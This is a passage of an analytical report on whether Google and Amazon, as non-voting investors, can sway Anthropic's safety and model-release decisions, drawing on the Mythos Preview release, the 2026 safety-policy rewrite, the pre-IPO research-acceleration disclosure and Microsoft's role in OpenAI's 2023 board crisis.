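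The courts have disagreed about the designation. On August 27 The Information reported that a judge had ordered the Pentagon to rescind the blacklisting, calling it illegal retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the Trump administration. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

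Anthropic's limits on military use come from its usage rules, which are separate from the safety policy. The procedure for Risk Reports therefore did not apply, and Amodei announced the refusal in his own name. The case tests how he and his colleagues respond to pressure, but not whether the board or the Trust would have stopped them from giving way.

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

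On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not offer it to the public. It gave access to about a dozen large partners and some 40 other organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. It also promised them up to $100 million in usage credits.

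Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to restrict Mythos Preview. The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, models that might sabotage their developers' work, and the automation of research, but not hacking. Five days before the announcement, Anthropic had clarified in a new version of the policy that it may pause development even where the policy does not call for it, a freedom it says it already had (Anthropic, 2026). Because the restriction was a matter of judgment, it is a better test of the company's priorities than a decision required by the policy.

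Trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction. They had no authority to order it, and under the policy then in force they could not yet demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic gave them that right on April 29, along with regular briefings and the power to approve the reviewers. The policy's changelog includes no reason for the change. Anthropic may have found the trustees' advice on Mythos useful, which would fit the timing.

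If the report about the trustees is accurate, they influenced a major release by talking to managers, even though they had no shares and no vote on the question. That would encourage those who want the Trust to matter before a crisis, and it would also show that advice alone can affect a release decision at Anthropic. Google had the same opportunity to advise managers if its consultation right was still in force, and it also had chips and money to offer.

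Anthropic certainly lost some sales by restricting the release of Mythos Preview, but probably fewer than one would expect from the model's abilities. Demand for Claude already exceeded the company's supply of chips that spring, and Mythos Preview was expensive to run. A general release would have used chips that were earning money by running other models. An investor might have accepted a limited launch on commercial grounds alone.

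Google was one of the launch partners, as were Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which also invest in Anthropic. Google could use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software, and it offered the model to selected customers through Vertex AI. The restriction also kept a powerful competitor to Gemini off the general market. Google lost some resale fees and some growth in the value of its stake, but it got early access that most companies did not. Google had little reason to object, so the decision does not show how Anthropic would respond if Google did.

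Excluding Google from the release would have been a harder test. If Anthropic had, for example, given the model only to nonprofit groups and government agencies until it had fixed the worst flaws, it would have denied a supplier and large shareholder both a security tool and a product to sell. Anthropic avoided this conflict by including its main cloud partners. It had a sound safety reason to include them, because software from Google, Amazon and Microsoft runs much of the internet and needed repairing first. Including them also suited Anthropic's investors, and the choice itself does not show how much that influenced the decision.

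Some of the promised benefit arrived. Anthropic (2026) reports in the foreword to its Public Benefit Report that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. That figure covers Claude models generally, so it is unclear how many of the discoveries depended on Mythos Preview. Anthropic continued the Mythos line, and in November *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) called Mythos 5.2 the company's newest released model.

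### A looser policy and a threshold before the listing

Shortly before these two decisions, Anthropic had changed its safety policy in a way that favored investors. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The rewrite of February 24, 2026, ended that unconditional commitment. Anthropic now lists what it plans to do on its own separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors don't.

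The company's reason is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument is serious and applies whether or not a company has investors, but the change also makes Anthropic less likely to have to withhold a profitable model. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presents the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy. Neither the announcement nor the policy's changelog identifies an investor or anyone else outside the company who asked for it. Only the managers, the board and the Trust have a formal role in such changes.

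GovAI, an AI policy research organization, gave the rewrite qualified support. Its analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, argues that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and points out that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

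The new policy faced its first major test just before the listing. Anthropic considers the policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research met if it observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, automation is the probable cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally make training nine times more effective each year. Doubling that rate would mean two years' progress in one, making training 81 times (9 × 9) more effective.

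In an amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. On November 10 it told investors that it had met it, based on what it expected from future models. It sold its shares to the public nine days later.

The judgment was close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Zinner reports that METR calculated from the company's own figures that progress was running at 1.97 times the normal rate. In the policy's example, that would mean about 76-fold progress a year instead of 81-fold. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that conclusion.

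With so much room for judgment, Anthropic could probably have defended waiting until after the sale, but it told buyers about a serious risk while the news could still have lowered the share price. This is modest evidence that concern for the offering did not control its safety assessments. Securities law also explains the disclosure well, because investors could have sued if the company had reached its conclusion before the sale and kept quiet. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages, which fits the legal explanation better than a wish to warn the public.

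Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop, but the policy commits it to ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and further testing of how its models behave. It also requires an outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 does not cross it, and its November finding was about the expected pace of progress, so it is unclear whether any current model triggers the review or Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model when no competitor is close.

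Critics wanted Anthropic to do much more. The day before the offering, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement criticizing Anthropic's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The offering still raised more than $81 billion. Google took part, exercising its option in full, so Anthropic's finding did not deter it. Google, which sells competing models and faces the same research race, may have seen the finding as good news about Anthropic's progress.

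### What evidence would settle the question

None of these decisions shows Anthropic refusing a request from Google. They are consistent with Anthropic being willing to resist such a request, but also with Google never having made one or being content with the results. Google's interests closely matched Anthropic's choice in the Mythos release and at least partly matched it in the Pentagon dispute. Private advice could also have changed a decision without the public knowing.

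Documents from both companies could separate these explanations, especially drafts and messages written before each decision.

| Explanation | What the documents would contain |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic resisted Google | A request from Google for a different decision, and a release plan that did not change |
| Google did not interfere | No request, and internal messages at Google that treat the matter as Anthropic's to decide |
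| The companies' interests agreed | Messages showing that Google already preferred the outcome Anthropic chose |
| Anthropic gave way | A request from Google, then a changed plan without new test results to justify it |
| Anthropic held back on its own | Drafts that drop an option because managers expect Google to dislike it |

The most useful case would be one in which Google clearly wanted the opposite of what Anthropic's safety staff recommended, because it would show whether Google could change the timing of a release. Google might want to delay a Claude model that had passed every test but threatened Gemini's sales, or to speed up the release of one that had failed a test but that Google's cloud customers badly wanted. An investigator would need the dated test results as well as the messages, because Anthropic might change its plan for a good technical reason on the same day that Google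 called.

Regulators have the best chance of seeing such documents. The British and American authorities obtained internal papers from both companies in 2024, before any of these decisions, and could ask for newer ones if they opened another inquiry. An outside reviewer of a Risk Report would see Anthropic's evidence about its models, but the policy does not require the report to list conversations with investors. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, but a phone call from Google would not in itself be a breach.

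Interference would be easier to detect if the officer recorded every contact with an investor about an unreleased model and Anthropic sent that record to the Trust with the Risk Report. The trustees could then compare the dates of those contacts with changes in the release plan. Board minutes would be a poor substitute, because Amodei and the officer normally make their decision before the board hears about it.

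## Microsoft at OpenAI and Amazon at Anthropic

Google has never openly opposed a decision at Anthropic, so outsiders have not seen the limits on its control tested. Microsoft and Amazon, which invested on similar terms, provide some evidence of how such limits work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote in choosing its members. Amazon owns slightly more of Anthropic than Google does, also without voting rights.

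### Microsoft and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had promised the subsidiary about $13 billion in return for a large share of its profits, and was its exclusive cloud provider. But the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so Microsoft had no formal say over the board. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors voted to dismiss Altman and remove Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

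| Date | Microsoft | Employees, other investors and the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 17 | Says it remains committed to the partnership | Brockman and three senior researchers resign |
| November 18–19 | Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, takes part in talks on Altman's return | Executives and investors press the board to reinstate Altman, but it appoints Emmett Shear instead |
| Late on November 19 | Nadella announces that Microsoft will hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues for a new research group | |
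| November 20 | Nadella says he will work with Altman at either company and wants OpenAI's governance to change | More than 500 of about 770 employees threaten in a letter to join Microsoft unless the board resigns, and over 700 eventually sign |
| November 21 | Its technology chief promises to match the employees' pay | The board agrees to Altman's return and to a new board |

OpenAI's board resisted investors for the whole weekend. It gave way after nearly all the employees had threatened in a letter to leave, which suggests that the letter mattered more than anything Microsoft told the directors.

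The employees had their own reasons to threaten to leave. Many were loyal to Altman, and his dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But Microsoft made the threat much easier to carry out. It had a license to most of OpenAI's technology and owned the computers that ran it, so the staff could have resumed much of their work there. Their letter said that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Some later told Business Insider that they had never wanted to work at Microsoft, but the directors could not have known how many were bluffing.

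Microsoft did not publicly threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power. Its offer to hire OpenAI's staff probably frightened the board more than the possibility of losing that computing power, because OpenAI could have done little with it without researchers.

Messages disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show Altman discussing candidates for the new board with Microsoft executives. On November 29 OpenAI announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting board observer. Microsoft gave up that position in July 2024, saying the new board had made good progress. Competition authorities in several countries were examining the partnership at the time.

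OpenAI has since used a board observer for a different purpose. Stokel-Walker reports that in September 2026 Paul Christiano, a former trustee of Anthropic's Trust, became a director of the foundation that controls OpenAI and a non-voting observer on the commercial company's board. An observer can watch for safety problems or for commercial secrets, depending on who sends them.

In March 2025 the British regulator decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, but not control. Four months earlier it had found that Google had no such influence over Anthropic. Neither investor could vote for directors, so the findings most likely differed because of how heavily OpenAI depended on one supplier.

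An independent review found that OpenAI's directors removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about AI safety, according to Stokel-Walker. The episode is evidence that a non-voting investor can help reverse a board's choice of chief executive. Because the dispute was not about releasing a model, it is weaker evidence that such an investor can change a release date.

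In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, and Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed it. Microsoft didn't need a vote or board seat at OpenAI to run the test because it already had the model. Google also runs Claude on its own servers, but it is unclear whether its contracts with Anthropic would ever give it an unreleased version.

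### Whether it could happen at Anthropic

If Anthropic's board dismissed Dario Amodei for insisting on releasing a model that had failed a safety test, Google or Amazon could offer him and his staff jobs and chips, as Microsoft did with Altman. California generally does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Anthropic's staff also own shares, and the price would fall within minutes of the news.

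Google and Amazon lack Microsoft's biggest advantage, which was being OpenAI's only cloud provider, because Anthropic uses several. No public document gives Google or Amazon a license to develop Claude further, so employees who left Anthropic for either company would probably have to work on other models. Regulators might also treat hiring most of Anthropic's staff as a merger, as the UK's Competition and Markets Authority did when Microsoft hired from Inflection.

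Anthropic's board would be harder to replace as well. No separate body appointed OpenAI's directors, and the crisis there ended when three of the four who had dismissed Altman agreed to leave. If the directors chosen by the Trust resigned from Anthropic's board, the trustees would choose their successors, so the protesters would have to win over the trustees too. This would slow a revolt but might not defeat it, because employees could still leave en masse if the trustees kept their directors in place.

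Anthropic's founders would also need an investor's help less than Altman did, because he had no shareholder votes to use against OpenAI's board. They control the general vote and can apparently overrule the Trust if the employees agree. A repeat of the OpenAI crisis at Anthropic would therefore probably show the power of the founders and staff more than Google's. An offer of jobs from Google would matter most if the founders failed to overrule the Trust and had to threaten to leave.

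### What Amazon's 12 percent limit counts

Unlike most investors, Amazon began by buying convertible notes in Anthropic. It bought $8 billion of them between 2023 and 2025 and converted some into non-voting preferred stock in early 2025 and early 2026, according to its first-quarter report (Amazon, 2026). It later bought shares for cash as well. Two days before the listing, Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7 percent of the company, or 23.8 percent if it converted every note, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The final figures were 14.6 and 23.6 percent.

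Both are above the 12 percent limit in Amazon's agreement, which applies to the conversion of notes, not total ownership. But the final prospectus figures collected by Cape Fear Advisors show that this cannot be the whole explanation.

Notes converted into about 293 million shares at the listing. Without those shares, Amazon would have held 1.644 billion of 12.927 billion outstanding shares, or 12.7 percent. If the limit compared all of Amazon's shares with all outstanding shares, Amazon would already have exceeded it, and none of the notes could have converted.

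The limit probably uses a larger total. If Amazon converted as many notes as the limit allowed, its 1.936 billion shares were exactly 12 percent of that total, which must then be

1.936 billion / 0.12 = 16.1 billion shares

Anthropic had 13.2 billion shares outstanding after the listing, or 18.1 billion counting every share it may have to issue. Without the shares for Amazon's unconverted notes, the larger number falls to 16.6 billion. A total of 16.1 billion would therefore fit a fully diluted count that includes most staff awards but not those notes.

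The limit might instead exclude some of Amazon's shares, such as those it bought for cash. To bring Amazon down to 12 percent of outstanding shares, the limit would have to exclude about 350 million. Amazon has paid Anthropic about $10 billion beyond the notes, so it would have had to buy those shares at an average of about $29 each. Other investors paid $58.90 in May, but Amazon made at least half of its purchases in the spring, when Anthropic's valuation was much lower. This explanation is possible, but it requires a lower average price than seems likely.

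On either reading, the number 12 alone understates the stake Amazon can hold in Anthropic. The same could be true of Google's 14.99 percent limit, which is also a percentage of an unclear total.

### Why Amazon can afford to wait

Amazon lost little by declining to waive the limit at the listing. Its remaining notes convert into about 1.55 billion shares, worth roughly $128 billion at the offer price, and gain value as the share price rises. Until the notes convert, Amazon also keeps a lender's priority over shareholders if Anthropic fails.

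The main risk to Amazon is repayment in cash. At the average conversion price of $3.37, the remaining notes represent only about $5 billion of principal, so Amazon would lose almost the entire $128 billion if Anthropic repaid them instead of issuing shares. If the notes have not converted as their due date approaches, Amazon will have a very strong reason to waive the limit. The limit is therefore unlikely to hold down Amazon's stake permanently.

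Amazon could also make room under the limit by selling shares. If it sold 100 million, it could convert notes into at least 100 million more and keep its percentage about the same. The shares it sold would gain votes once unaffiliated buyers held them, as Google's would. By repeating this, Amazon could slowly turn all its notes into cash without waiving the limit.

### How Amazon's terms compare with Google's

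| | Google | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stake at the listing | 13.4% | 14.6% |
| Limit | 14.99%, on purchases under the 2026 agreement | 12%, on converting notes |
| Who can waive the limit | Google | Amazon |
| Votes | None, except where the law requires one | The same |
| Board rights | No seat or observer | No seat; any observer right is not public |
| Convertible notes | None outstanding | Enough to raise its stake to 23.6% |
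| Conditional funding | $10 billion left, linked to Anthropic's revenue | $15 billion left in mid-2026, linked to Amazon's deliveries |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $121.3 billion through July 2033 | $110 billion through April 2036 |

Google's minimum is larger and covers a shorter period, so it averages $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11 billion for Amazon's. Even so, in May 2026 Anthropic (2026) called Amazon's cloud its primary provider and training partner. Amazon announced that its deal with Anthropic covered three generations of Trainium chips, with an option on later ones.

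Google's funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, so delaying a model release can delay the money. A safety delay does not affect Amazon's facility, originally up to $20 billion, because it becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to draw on it. But if Amazon delivers late, Anthropic has to wait for both the chips and the money, just when it might need cash to rent replacements.

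Now that Anthropic is listed, it pays for these draws with common stock. If it drew $15 billion at $83 a share, Amazon would receive about 181 million shares and own 15.8 percent of the company without converting any notes. The 12 percent limit would prevent this only if it covers the facility as well as the notes.

Non-voting shares also make both investors less visible. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that Anthropic's prospectus defines principal holders and related persons by their voting securities, which leaves its two largest corporate shareholders out of the sections meant to disclose such relationships. Nasdaq requires independent directors to review transactions with related parties, but Google's stake of an eighth or more of the company would not by itself trigger that review, even for a $10 billion contract.

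Amazon's accounts may soon show whether it considers its influence over Anthropic significant. American accounting rules require a special method for common stock that gives its owner significant influence over a company, and they treat the company's dependence on the owner's technology as one sign of such influence. Amazon did not use that method for its preferred stock in Anthropic. That stock became common stock at the listing, so Amazon and its auditors will have to consider again whether the method applies.

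### Amazon's warning to the government

In June 2026 Amazon may have helped take two Claude models off the market without using any right in its agreements with Anthropic. On June 12 the Trump administration, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them in response. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about the models with senior officials that week, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

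*Amazon CEO reportedly raised Anthropic model concerns before government crackdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks, and that Jassy told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and other officials about it. Amazon replied that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details of those discussions.

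The reports do not establish that Jassy caused the order. Other executives had also raised concerns, and the government may have had its own evidence. Amazon's motive is also uncertain. It sells competing models, but it resells Claude and owned a large part of Anthropic, so it stood to lose money when Anthropic's models became unavailable. That makes sincere concern about security more plausible than an attempt to harm a competitor.

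None of the limits on Google would prevent it from doing the same. Google employs excellent security researchers and has good access to officials. It could report a real flaw in a new Claude model and let the government delay the release, which would help Gemini. Contracts should not forbid such reports, because the flaw might be dangerous. The best protection is for officials to have independent experts test the model before acting on a competitor's findings.

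### Whether rival investors check each other

In its decision on Google, the British regulator gave some weight to the fact that Anthropic has other investors with similar rights who may want different things. How well Google and Amazon check each other's influence depends on who benefits when Anthropic loses a sale.

If a delayed Claude model costs Anthropic $100 of profit, Google loses $13.40 through its shares and Amazon loses $14.60. Both also lose resale fees. Google comes out ahead only if Gemini wins enough of that business to cover its losses, at least $13.40 of the $100. In that case Google would favor the delay and Amazon would probably oppose it. If most of the customers went to OpenAI or spent less, both investors would lose money and might press for an earlier release.

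Amazon is a less dependable counterweight to Google than its stake in Anthropic suggests, because it also has a large interest in OpenAI. It invested $15 billion there in early 2026 and agreed to buy another $35 billion of stock if certain conditions are met. OpenAI's cloud commitments to Amazon total $138 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum. If customers left Claude for ChatGPT, Amazon would recover part of its loss. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted by Lichtenberg, that cloud companies may give priority to other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested."

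Google and Amazon limit each other's influence most when one of them asks Anthropic for special treatment. If Google asked to sell a new Claude model three months before anyone else, Amazon would object, and Anthropic's managers could cite that objection as a reason to refuse.

Google and Amazon would check each other least when Anthropic wanted to withhold a profitable model from everyone, because both would lose money. Rivalry between investors did not help OpenAI's directors when they fired Sam Altman. OpenAI also had several investors with different interests, but many of them wanted him back.

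Amazon's reported warning in June, by contrast, shows that a large investor may want a model restricted even when that hurts its own interests. But Amazon took its concern to the government, and its disagreement with Anthropic did nothing to restrain Google. Rivalry between investors can give Anthropic's managers freedom to choose, but it does not give either investor the authority to stop the other or give the managers a reason to be careful.
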